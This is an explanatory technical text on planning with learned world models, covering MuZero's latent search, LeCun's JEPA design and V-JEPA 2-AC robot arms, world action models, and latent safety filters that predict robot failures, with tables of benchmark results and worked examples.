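Grimm and colleagues also prove that each additional policy or value function can narrow the set of acceptable models, until only the true one remains. In an environment with 10 states and 2 actions, a transition table has 180 free numbers. Requiring the model to be correct for five independent value functions under both actions leaves at most 100 of them free, and requiring ten leaves none. A model that predicts winning accurately may therefore still mispredict damage, unless its developers require it to predict damage too.

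### What an inspector can see

Someone checking a MuZero plan for harm sees a reward, a value and a list of move probabilities at each step. As with any value function, a low value does not identify what goes wrong, and a harm that never affected the reward may not show up at all.

One remedy is to train a decoder that turns latent states back into pictures. Guei, Ju and colleagues did this for two board games and three Atari games in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024). The decoder had no consistent effect on how well MuZero played. In Go and Gomoku (a five-in-a-row game), the decoded boards were accurate for a few predicted steps but blurry after 20. In the Atari game Breakout, the decoder failed to show the ball even when it worked from the real, current screen.

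That agent still averaged 359 points in Breakout, far above the human score of about 30, so its latent state probably contained information about the ball. A decoded picture that shows nothing wrong is therefore weak evidence that an outcome is harmless. If developers can define the harm in advance, training the model to predict that harm directly is probably more reliable.

### Legal moves

AlphaZero's search used the rules to compute each next position, list the legal moves at every node, and stop when a game was over. MuZero's search uses the rules only at the root, where it can query the real game for the list of legal moves. This list acts as a legal-move mask, which sets the prior of every other move to zero. Deeper in the tree there is no mask, and the network's output includes many moves that are illegal in the position at that node.

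The search rarely tries illegal moves below the root because MuZero's training data contains none. MuZero masks illegal moves at the root, so it never plays them, and the visit shares it trains on are always zero for them. The network soon learns to give them a tiny prior. Suppose an illegal move deep in the tree has a prior of 0.0001 and no visits. Even when the other moves from that node have 800 visits between them, its score is only 1.29 × 0.0001 × √800, or about 0.004.

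MuZero's search tree can still contain illegal moves. Guei and colleagues decoded a Gomoku search tree and found stones placed on occupied points and moves played after the game was won. Moves after the end did little harm, because MuZero's training treats a finished game as a state that no further move can change. In Gomoku, the value estimates stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end. Illegal moves inside the tree can distort an estimate, but MuZero can never play one, because the mask at the root excludes them.

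Atari games don't need a mask. The console accepts any of its 18 inputs at any time, although some have no effect.

An agent without a supplied list loses more than the guarantee at the root:

- It may attempt something impossible in the real world and have to deal with the result.
- It can no longer treat a missing action as an impossible one. In MuZero's records, a move that never occurs in a kind of position is usually illegal or bad. In a robot's records, it may simply be something that nobody has tried. A low prior hides a useful untried action just as well as an impossible one.
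- It may not be able to list its options at all. A robot arm has infinitely many possible movements, so a search has to sample a few candidates and may miss the right one.

The agent could instead learn which actions are valid. *Assessing Policy, Loss and Planning Combinations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a design that predicts a mask for every state in the tree, similar to learned affordances in robotics. Even a perfect mask would still allow valid but harmful actions, such as giving away the queen in chess or deleting the wrong folder.

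### Results in games

In 2019, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with a smaller network. In Go, it performed about as well as a search that used the true rules when both had up to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training. For each board game, MuZero used 1,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to play the training games and 16 more to train the network.

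MuZero beat R2D2, the best earlier agent, on 42 of 57 Atari games. The table scales scores so that random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. MuZero Reanalyze is a version that learns more from each frame by searching old positions again with the latest network. Neither R2D2 nor LASER uses a world model.

| Agent | Frames of experience | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
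| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% | not reported |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

MuZero scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare. Search mattered less in Atari games than in Go. Atari scores stopped improving at about 100 simulations per move, and the trained agent played well even when it followed its prior without searching. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model was less accurate in Atari games.

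### How a search copes with an inaccurate model

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured the accuracy of MuZero's learned model in two simple control tasks and Breakout. The model predicted rewards well over one or two steps, but its errors grew with the horizon, even when the actions came from the agent's own policy. The errors were largest for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to take.

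The team then replaced the prior with equal probabilities for all actions, so that it no longer guided the search. The search failed completely in Breakout and in a spacecraft-landing task, and did poorly at balancing a pole. With the prior restored, searching improved on the prior alone in the two control tasks but not in Breakout. These tests were harsher than normal use because the team also removed MuZero's value estimates to isolate the model. But they do show that the prior keeps the search among actions the model has seen, much as Dreamer 4 stays close to its imitation policy. This limits both model exploitation and how much the agent can improve on its current policy by searching.

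Guei and colleagues found that averaging also helps in Go, because Q is the mean of value estimates for many predicted states, and estimates that are too high partly cancel those that are too low. In their experiments, larger searches improved play in Go and Gomoku, but scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once a search ran to thousands of simulations.

### Search with learned models in 2025 and 2026

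Recent work extends MuZero's design to more varied tasks. In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model, ScaleZero, on 26 Atari games, 18 simulated control tasks and 4 text adventures. It performed about as well as separate agents trained on one task each. When an earlier model, UniZero, trained on eight games at once, it learned easy ones such as Pong but then collapsed on harder ones. Of the changes made for ScaleZero, dividing the network into specialised parts and sending each input to only a few of them helped most. *OptionZero* (2025) lets the search plan with learned sequences of several actions as well as single actions.

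COMET, an agent introduced in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026), represents each object in a scene with its own latent vector. On eight tasks, including simulated robot manipulation, it learned faster on average early in training than the methods it was compared with. Separate vectors may also make it easier to check how a plan affects a particular object, though the experiments did not test this.

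*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model in place of the simulator. The model predicts legal moves and the next board as readable text, and it plays chess at grandmaster level.

Guei and colleagues point to two applications of MuZero outside games: controlling the data rate in video compression and deciding where a program's data should sit in memory. As in games, the score is clear and a failed attempt does little harm. ScaleZero and COMET ran only in games and simulations.

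According to *LaLa-World* (2026), many recent world models in robotics predict only future states, not rewards or values, and the planner samples action sequences and looks for one that leads to a goal image.

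## Robots that choose movements by predicting what they will see

A robot can plan its movements from a goal image instead of a reward. It predicts what its camera will show after each candidate movement and picks the movement whose predicted view looks most like the goal. Meta tested this on robot arms in 2025 with its V-JEPA 2-AC model. The approach comes from a larger design by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who argues that language models lack the kind of world model the design depends on.

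### LeCun's design: a world model and a fixed cost

LeCun (2022) described the design in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Three of the design's six modules do the planning. An actor proposes sequences of actions, a world model predicts the states they lead to, and a cost module scores those states. The agent uses these scores for model predictive control, minimizing cost instead of maximizing reward. The other three modules interpret sensor data, store recent states and costs, and adjust the system to the current task.

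Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) divides the cost into two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired, so training cannot change it. It rises if the agent suffers damage or breaks a behavioural constraint its designers coded in. The second part is a critic, a trained network that predicts future intrinsic cost, much as Dreamer's critic predicts future reward.

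The coded constraints act as guardrails because they apply to every plan. In the cup example, designers could fix the penalty for a fall at 10, and no later training would lower it. But the penalty applies to predicted states, so it is always zero if the world model never predicts a fall. Even when the model does predict one, the cost module still has to recognise a fallen cup in a latent vector. A forum post, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that the design could lead to controllable and kind machines only if someone first solves a hard technical problem involving the intrinsic cost.

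LeCun proposed a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) for the world model. An encoder turns one stretch of video into a latent state, and a predictor uses that state to predict the latent state of the next stretch. The network doesn't have to generate the next frame, so the encoder can drop details that are nearly impossible to predict, such as the position of each leaf on a roadside tree. DreamerV3, in contrast, learns by reconstructing its observations.

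LeCun also wanted to stack these models. An upper level might predict that a cook making crêpes will fetch flour, milk and eggs, while a lower level predicts the cook's hand movements over a much shorter time. The upper level's plan would set subgoals for the lower one.

LeCun argues that autoregressive language models, which generate text one word at a time, have no such model of the physical world. In a talk in Seoul in October 2026, he accepted that next-word prediction works well for programming and mathematics, but said most information about the real world is far less predictable than language. As evidence, he said a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a car that drives itself in all conditions. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the talk in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026).

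LeCun has left Meta to build world models at his start-up, AMI Labs, and considers language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In November 2026, he said again that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence (IT之家, 2026, *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能*).

### V-JEPA 2-AC: from internet video to a robot arm

LeCun and his colleagues at Meta built a version of the planning part, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) describe in *V-JEPA 2*. They first trained an encoder with a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They removed patches from each clip, and a predictor had to supply the latent vectors of the missing patches:

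loss = ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

Here x is the clip with patches missing, y is the full clip, and Δ marks the positions of the missing patches. E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and the bars denote the sum of the absolute differences. The target comes from Ē, a copy of the encoder whose weights change more slowly, and sg holds that target fixed, as in Dreamer's loss. The slower copy and the fixed target guard against Zhu's extreme case, in which the encoder returns the same vector for every clip.

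Internet video contains no record of motor commands, so the model could not yet compare movements. The team froze the encoder and trained a second predictor, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of recordings of a remotely controlled Franka robot arm. The recordings included successes and failures, with no labels for the task or outcome.

Seven numbers describe the arm's state: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. An action is the change in these numbers from one frame to the next, a quarter of a second later. The new predictor takes the latent state of the current frame, the arm's state and an action, and predicts the latent state of the next frame. The training loss also covers two-step rollouts to limit compounding error.

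To choose a movement, the system encodes the current camera image as z and the goal image as z_goal. It then looks for the actions with the lowest "energy", the distance between the predicted end and the goal:

energy(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

The search uses the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw many candidate actions from a normal distribution with a mean of zero.
2. Run each candidate through the world model and compute its energy.
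3. Keep the candidates with the lowest energy, and set the distribution's mean and spread to match theirs.
4. Repeat for several rounds, then return the final mean.

Suppose the gripper has to move 5 cm to the right, and the first round draws movements of −6, −2, 0, 3 and 7 cm. If the energy equalled the remaining distance in centimetres, these movements would score 11, 7, 5, 2 and 2. The best two have a mean of 5 cm and a spread of 2 cm, so the second round draws its candidates from around the correct movement.

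The real search used 800 candidates, ten rounds and a horizon of one step, and took 16 seconds per movement on one graphics card. The team limited each movement to about 13 cm because larger ones were unusual in the training data. Like MuZero's prior, this limit keeps the search to actions whose results the model is more likely to predict accurately.

### What the arms could do

Dreamer's robots learned by practising for hours in the place where they were tested. V-JEPA 2-AC controlled arms in two labs that did not appear in its training data, with only one camera and no practice in either lab. The V-JEPA 2-AC team ran ten trials of each task in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a policy that imitates demonstrations and has no world model, after training Octo further on the full collection of arm recordings.

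| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a target | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Each success rate comes from only 20 trials, so it is imprecise. A result of 65%, or 13 successes, is compatible with a true rate from about 41% to 85%. But the advantage over Octo on most of the object tasks is too large to be due to chance.

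The model was not especially precise. In one reaching test, the correct movement was 10 cm, but the energy was lowest at about 5 cm in the same direction. Replanning corrects errors like this because the arm can cover the remaining distance in later steps. The arm came within 4 cm of the target in all three reaching tests that the team plotted.

The planner looks only one step ahead, so it picks the movement that makes the next view look most like the goal. But to fetch a cup, the gripper may first have to move away from the cup's destination. The team therefore supplied three goal images for the pick-and-place tasks: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination and the object in place. The system worked towards these for 4, 10 and 4 steps respectively. By choosing the images, people in effect did the long-range planning that LeCun assigned to the upper level of his design.

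The system also lacks LeCun's fixed guardrails. Its energy measures only the distance to the goal image, so knocking over a glass raises the energy only to the extent that it makes the view less like that image. Robot safety filters, covered in the next section, add a separate check for harm.

The system was also sensitive to camera position. It had to infer from the image which way each command would move the arm, often without the robot's base in view. The team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked for all the experiments.

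Predicting in latent space made the search much faster. The team ran the same kind of search with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia that they had trained further on the arm recordings. For each action, Cosmos took four minutes to evaluate 800 candidates, while V-JEPA 2-AC evaluated 8,000 in 16 seconds. An 18-step pick-and-place task therefore takes 72 minutes of planning with Cosmos and about 5 minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC. In the lab where the team compared them, Cosmos failed every pick-and-place trial, while V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80% of those with a cup and 50% of those with a box. Cosmos had a tenth as many candidates to choose from, so these results do not show that its individual predictions were worse.

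### World action models

Even 16 seconds per movement is too slow for most work. A world action model avoids the search by predicting future video and the robot's actions together. It usually consists of a video generator and a smaller network called the action expert. Given a camera image and an instruction, the generator predicts how the scene should change, and the action expert uses the generator's internal features to infer which movements would bring about that change.

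Unlike an ordinary world model, a world action model usually produces the action instead of taking it as input, so it is closer to a policy. It does not compare two proposed movements or predict what a movement chosen by another program would do.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Video Prediction Policy 2*, present a system of this type called VPP2, built on an open video generator with 14 billion parameters. They trained it in three stages:

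1. The generator learned to predict a complete short task from one image and a detailed caption.
2. The team trained it to predict the next eight seconds of robot video and compressed the generation process into a single pass.
3. They added an action expert that produces two seconds of movement at a time.

A full cycle takes about 0.22 seconds, of which the video prediction takes 0.12.

The first stage made the generated videos much more likely to follow instructions. The team gave several generators 50 image-instruction pairs, and a GPT-based grader judged whether each resulting robot video followed its instruction. The original generator succeeded in 4% of cases and VPP2 in 90%. A version trained on fixed-length clips instead of complete tasks succeeded in 42%.

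The team then tested VPP2 on a physical ALOHA, a two-armed robot, in ten categories of tasks. The training data included recordings of this type of robot, but VPP2 received no extra training for the tasks. It succeeded 58.5% of the time, compared with 40.0% for π0.5, a vision-language-action model (a policy built from a model for images and text), and 20.5% for Fast-WAM, another world action model. π0.5 and Fast-WAM had trained on the same ALOHA recordings.

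Guo and colleagues also report results that bear on LeCun's claim about language models. The results come from RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark with 42 tasks for two-armed robots. After training for the benchmark, VPP2 came first with a success rate of 32.3%. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra came second with 22.5%, well ahead of π0.5 at 6.9%.

| RoboDojo tasks | VPP2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
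| Precise movements | 35.2% | 4.0% |
| Long sequences | 37.0% | 8.3% |
| Tasks that require memory | 55.6% | 38.7% |
| Randomised scenes | 12.6% | 28.3% |
| Unfamiliar task instructions | 4.1% | 31.0% |

The results for precise movements fit LeCun's view that physical control needs more than language, but the results for unfamiliar instructions are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models are a dead end for robots. GPT-6 Astra presumably learned from images as well as text, so its score does not show how much a model can learn from text alone.

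The two kinds of model can also work together. When a vision-language model chose each subtask and VPP2 carried it out, the average success rate on five selected groups of RoboDojo tasks rose from 27.6% to 57.6%. The vision-language model did the job that people had done for V-JEPA 2-AC when they chose its goal images.

### Does it help to imagine the future at run time?

Generating video takes most of the computation in a world action model. Fast-WAM therefore trains on video prediction but skips it when the robot is running, on the theory that prediction helps mainly during training. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, tested this theory with two versions of a system that had the same video generator, training data and amount of training. The action expert could read the generator's features for future frames in one version, but only those for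 the current frame in the other.

The table shows their success rates on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks.

| Test | With future frames | Current frame only |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Familiar tasks with changes to the camera, lighting, layout and other conditions | 67.7% | 53.8% |
| Training with 10 demonstrations per task instead of 40 to 50 | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| New tasks, with no data about them | 6.3% | 2.1% |
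| New tasks, after training on video of them without actions | 69.9% | 5.9% |

On familiar tasks, robots perform almost as well without predicting what they will see at run time, as Fast-WAM had reported. Skipping the prediction hurts performance when conditions change or demonstrations are scarce, and hurts it most when the system has to learn a new task from video alone. With or without prediction, the system can't do much with a new task if it has no data about it.

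The team then measured how much of the future the system has to generate. The video generator turns random noise into a clear video in ten passes. When the team stopped it after the first pass, the future frames were still pure noise, yet the action expert performed almost as well as with all ten. On one group of tasks, the system scored 8 to 90 points higher with this single pass than the version without future frames, depending on the test. The other nine passes added at most 1.8 points.

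The first pass already computes internal features about where the scene is heading, and the action expert reads those features instead of the finished picture. The generator had learned to compute them from noise. When the team retrained the system with zeros instead, its success rate on new tasks shown only on video fell from 97% to 10%.

The team's own system, Simple-WAM, uses only this first pass. It takes 75 milliseconds to produce a batch of movements, compared with 287 for full video generation and 62 without future frames. However, it no longer produces a video that a person or another program could check for safety before the robot moves. As with MuZero, an inspector would need a decoder for the internal features.

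Tests on a physical two-armed robot gave similar results. On four familiar tasks, with 30 trials each, the three versions' success rates differed by at most 2.3 points. When the lighting, background or layout changed, the success rate fell to 25% for the version without future frames and was 69% for Simple-WAM. On a new task that the systems had learned only from video, success rates were 10% without future frames, 69% with full video generation and 88% with Simple-WAM.

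Training on video before introducing actions also helps. In *ZERITH V2.5*, Han, Ruby and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of spending 30,000 training updates on the same demonstrations. Systems that spent the first 3,000 updates on video alone scored 18 to 19 points higher on LIBERO tasks with changed conditions than systems that learned video and actions together from the start. The gain disappeared when the team used the improved weights only as a starting point for the action policy and left the video generator unimproved. The policy therefore seems to benefit from using a better predictor while it runs. The finished robot succeeded in 97 of 100 pick-and-place trials, but in only 8 of 20 attempts to line a bin.

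In both studies, the benefit comes from giving a policy better information about the likely future. The robots did not compare the consequences of several actions at run time, so the results do not measure the value of planning in LeCun's sense.

### Does the predicted video follow the command?

Some robotic world models take actions as input and generate video of the result. Developers use them as simulators to train policies without wearing out a robot. This works only if the video shows what the actions would really do. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six such models on 1,750 action sequences from 50 simulated tasks.

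Some sequences came from expert demonstrations. The others were expert actions replayed from a different starting point, slightly altered expert actions, actions from a trained policy, and samples from the wider range of feasible movements. The team ran every sequence in a conventional simulator to find out what should happen, then used each world model to generate a video from the same starting point.

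The team first checked whether each video showed a clear image, smooth motion, a visible gripper and an intact arm. They then used a separate network to extract the gripper's path from the video and compared it with the true path. On the simulator's own videos, this network located the gripper to within 3.3 mm on average. The final score combines the errors in position and rotation. A video that fails the visual check receives a fixed penalty instead.

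When trained only on expert demonstrations, all six models did worse on the other actions, with error scores rising by 0.022 to 0.048 metres. In some videos, the image became incoherent. In others, the robot moved smoothly and plausibly but did not follow the command. The plausible videos are more dangerous because nothing in them shows a planner or a human viewer that the prediction is wrong.

This problem is similar to that of the robot whose records contained no falling cups. Expert demonstrations show mostly competent movements, so a model trained on them can learn to predict competent movement regardless of the command. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, MiraBench, in which world models' predictions sometimes did not reflect a change to an action that should have caused a failure.

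Training on a wider range of actions, including failures, reduced the error in all six models. The team also built its own model, WorldSync, with two extra training tasks. In one, the model has to use its video features to predict how the gripper moves. In the other, it receives two actions from the same starting point and has to predict how their outcomes differ.

In a test on ten tasks, the wider data reduced the average path error from 0.031 to 0.020, and the extra training tasks reduced it to 0.014. Across all 50 tasks, however, WorldSync's error of 0.0234 was barely lower than the 0.0237 of the best existing model trained on the wider data. Training an existing model on the wider data therefore gives much of the improvement without a new design.

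The team trained policies for physical robots inside two of the models, WorldSync and an existing model called Ctrl-World, which had been trained on expert demonstrations. Each success rate comes from 25 trials.

| Task | Before practice | After practice in Ctrl-World | After practice in WorldSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cups | 48% | 56% | 68% |
| Pack and seal a box | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Move bread from a toaster | 76% | 84% | 96% |
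| Put pens in a holder | 72% | 64% | 88% |

Across the four tasks, the policies succeeded in 59 of 100 trials before practice, 61 after practising in Ctrl-World and 78 after practising in WorldSync. The two models differ in both design and training data, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the extra training tasks from those of the wider data. But both policies had the same amount of real interaction and simulated practice, so the quality of the simulator is the most likely reason for the gap.

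## Robot safety filters that use a world model to predict failure

A safety filter checks each action that a robot's ordinary policy proposes. It allows the action if the robot could still avoid failure after taking it, and otherwise substitutes a safer one. Unlike DreamerV3 and V-JEPA 2-AC, a filter handles harm separately from the task, so engineers can use the same filter with different policies or with a robot that a person steers by remote control.

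### Finding the point of no return

Many filters rely on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control engineering that works out which states can still avoid failure. It uses two definitions:

- The failure set, F, contains the states that count as failures, such as a cup lying on its side. A margin function, ℓ(s), describes the set: it is negative inside F and zero or positive elsewhere.
- The safety value function, V(s), is the lowest margin the robot will ever reach from state s if it does its best to stay safe. If V(s) is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does.

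If f(s, a) is the state that follows action a, the value function satisfies a recursive equation:

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}

The worst moment is either now or later, and the robot picks the action that makes the worst later moment as harmless as possible. An ordinary value function adds up rewards, so a large reward can make up for a fall. This one takes the minimum over time, so later success cannot cancel the worst moment.

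Take a cart rolling towards the edge of a platform. Its state is its distance to the edge, d, in metres and its speed, v, in metres per second. Once a second it can speed up by 1, keep its speed or brake by 1, and it then moves forward by its new speed. The margin is simply d, so the cart fails when d drops below zero. A cart that brakes from a speed of 3 covers another 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 metres. In general,

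V(d, v) = d − v(v − 1)/2.

Suppose the cart is 5 metres from the edge at a speed of 3.

| Action | Next distance | Next speed | V of the next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 1 | 4 | 1 − 6 = −5 |
| Keep speed | 2 | 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Brake | 3 | 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 |

The value of the current state is min{5, 2} = 2, because a cart that brakes now stops 2 metres short of the edge. If the policy proposes to keep the speed, the filter brakes instead, because one second later the cart would be 2 metres from the edge and unable to stop in time. At 8 metres from the edge, keeping the speed leads to a state with a value of 2, so the filter does not interfere.

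This calculation assumes the brakes work as modelled. On a wet floor where the first second of braking has no effect, the cart at 5 metres rolls 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres and goes over. Engineers can allow for such errors by requiring V to exceed a positive threshold ε. With ε = 2, the filter would start braking at 8 metres. The cart would then stop safely on the wet floor, but the filter would also brake needlessly on a dry one.

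A computer can solve the equation on a grid when the state consists of two or three numbers. A robot that works from camera images has no such compact state, and nobody knows how to write a formula for how close it is to a spill.

### Latent safety filters

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, moved the calculation into a learned world model. Their method has four steps:

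1. Train a world model on recordings of the robot, including some failures.
2. Label the recorded images as safe or failed, and train a classifier on the latent states. Its output, ℓ(z), replaces the hand-written margin.
3. Use reinforcement learning inside the world model to learn the value function and a fallback policy that picks the safest action.
4. At run time, predict the latent state that would follow the proposed action. If its value is at or below the threshold, carry out the fallback action instead.

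Step 3 uses a discounted form of the equation, which makes the learning converge:

V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ℓ(z), max over a of E[V(z′)]}

The expectation, E, averages over the next latent states, z′, that the world model considers possible.

The team first tested the filter on a problem with a known answer, a simulated car that has to steer around an obstacle. Using images and the car's heading, the filter wrongly rated 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. Its fallback policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 difficult starting points, compared with 246 for a version that knew the car's exact position. When the training data contained no right turns, the filter also rated states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car.

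The second task was to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The robot was allowed to touch and tilt them, so a rule against collisions would not have worked. In one recorded failure, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier did not detect a fallen block until step 28. Over 50 trials, the filter cut the failure rate of a DreamerV3 policy from 36% to 20% and raised its success rate from 64% to 80%. The policy had already been trained with a penalty for knocking blocks over.

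In the physical test, a robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of careful lifts and 150 of spills. The team trained a bad policy on demonstrations with a secretly sealed bag, so it learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. This policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. If the filter made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Three of the four remaining spills involved a single Skittle. The filter did not hinder a good policy, which spilled one Skittle in 15 trials both with and without it.

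The same filter worked on Skittles bags in other colours and on a table with a black cloth, but it failed to prevent spills from the stiffer bags of classic and peanut M&M's. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognised these bags as similar objects but the world model mispredicted how they would move.

### Harms the camera does not show

A filter can only prevent a failure that its latent state represents. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* with a robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax went above 72°C. It failed in 17 of 20 trials with an ordinary colour camera, but succeeded every time when an infrared camera was added.

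In a second experiment, the robot tilted an opaque bottle full of rice. The recordings included both full and empty bottles, which look the same from outside. In more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the model that used only a colour camera had predicted a spill probability below 20%. When the model also used a touch sensor on the gripper, this happened once in 50 trials.

Hot wax looks much like cooler wax, so the colour camera barely shows the failure, while spilled rice is easy to see but only once it is too late. Kim and colleagues reduced the wax problem by using infrared images during training only, which taught the encoder to pick up faint visual signs of heat. For the rice, they made the robot more cautious by an amount based on the model's measured accuracy. Both changes made the robot safer but led to more unnecessary interventions.

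### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

World models also make wrong predictions in situations their training data does not cover. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a model's training data never showed a car entering a forbidden area. When a rollout steered the car into that area, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe spot elsewhere. A value function trained on such rollouts would rate driving into the area as safe.

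Their filter, UNISafe, counts a prediction as a failure if the model has too little experience to make it. Several networks each predict the next latent state as a probability distribution. The uncertainty, u, is the entropy (spread) of their averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual ones. If all the networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, u is zero, because the outcome is random but the networks agree on how random. If each confidently predicts something different, u is high. The new margin is

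min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where κ is a positive constant and ε is here the limit on uncertainty. A transition with u above ε has a negative margin even if the classifier finds nothing wrong. Since the value function and the fallback policy train on this margin, the robot learns to turn back before it reaches unfamiliar territory.

The team set ε with conformal prediction, a way to choose a threshold from held-out data. Each held-out recording gets a score near the top of its range of uncertainty values. With 99 recordings and a tolerance of 5%, ε would be the 95th smallest score. A new recording of the same kind would score above ε at most 5% of the time. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but not the share of dangerous unfamiliar situations that the filter misses.

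The main simulated test had 1,000 trials, in which an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe, counting randomness as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the earlier filter, but it overrode the policy about five times as often. The version that did not separate uncertainty from limited data and uncertainty from randomness had slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of the trials unfinished. On a physical arm, UNISafe also reduced collapses when the team replayed 50 recorded failed moves in the block-stacking game Jenga.

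### When the networks agree and are wrong

Disagreement between networks reveals an error only if they make different mistakes. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, drove a simulated car into a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The predictions of UNISafe's networks still agreed, so the uncertainty stayed below its limit until the car crashed. Another filter, from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026), adjusts its threshold when its value estimates contradict each other. The car crashed with this filter too, because estimates that all come from the same wrong model can be consistent.

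Cao and Bansal instead compare the latent state the model predicted with the one the encoder infers from the next image. The recent errors set a radius, q, and the filter uses the lowest value within that distance of the next prediction:

V̄(ẑ) = min of V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

If the cart at 8 metres keeps a speed of 3 metres per second, its predicted distance is 5 metres and the value is 2. If recent predictions have been off by up to 1 metre and 1 metre per second, the worst case is a distance of 4 metres and a speed of 4 metres per second. The value is then −2, so the filter brakes.

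One study tested four filters in 480 runs on a physical arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, replaying movements that had previously succeeded or failed. Under familiar conditions, all four filters rescued many of the failed movements. When the camera images arrived late, the best of the older filters rescued half as many as the new filter. In a simulated task with a similar mismatch, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled because it classed many states as unfamiliar.

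The new filter becomes more cautious only after it observes an error, so this adjustment cannot prevent an accident that occurs with the first error. To reduce this risk, the filter starts each run with the largest radius. Its statistical guarantee limits how often prediction errors exceed the radius, but does not directly limit failures.

### SafeDreamer and where to put the safety labels

SafeDreamer, which Huang, Ji and colleagues published in 2024, adds a predicted cost to Dreamer's world model. The cost of a step might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The agent looks for behaviour with a high predicted reward whose predicted total cost stays within a budget, b:

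maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ], subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ b

In the cup example, a limit of one fall per 100 attempts would rule out pushing, which causes two per 100, however much a successful push is worth. SafeDreamer kept safety violations close to zero in several simulated tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, including some where it had only camera images. At the time, methods that learned from images often failed to keep violations that low.

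The budget limits an average, while a reachability filter checks whether the robot can still avoid failure from its current state. SafeDreamer also learns the task and the limit together, so its safety does not carry over to another policy. Nakamura and colleagues did not test SafeDreamer, but they compared their filter with SQRL, an older method that overrides actions whose predicted risk is too high. In the block-lifting task, SQRL had a 28% failure rate with a risk limit of 0.1. Tightening the limit to 0.05 reduced the failure rate only to 22% and left 70% of trials unfinished. The latent safety filter had a 20% failure rate and finished every trial.

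SafeDreamer trains its world model directly on safety labels so that the latent state keeps the information needed for safety. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) compares this design with two others in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball to a goal and a block visible only to the camera may be in the way. The first filter uses the planner's ordinary latent state, the second uses the latent state of a world model also trained on safety labels, and the third has its own encoder trained only on the labels.

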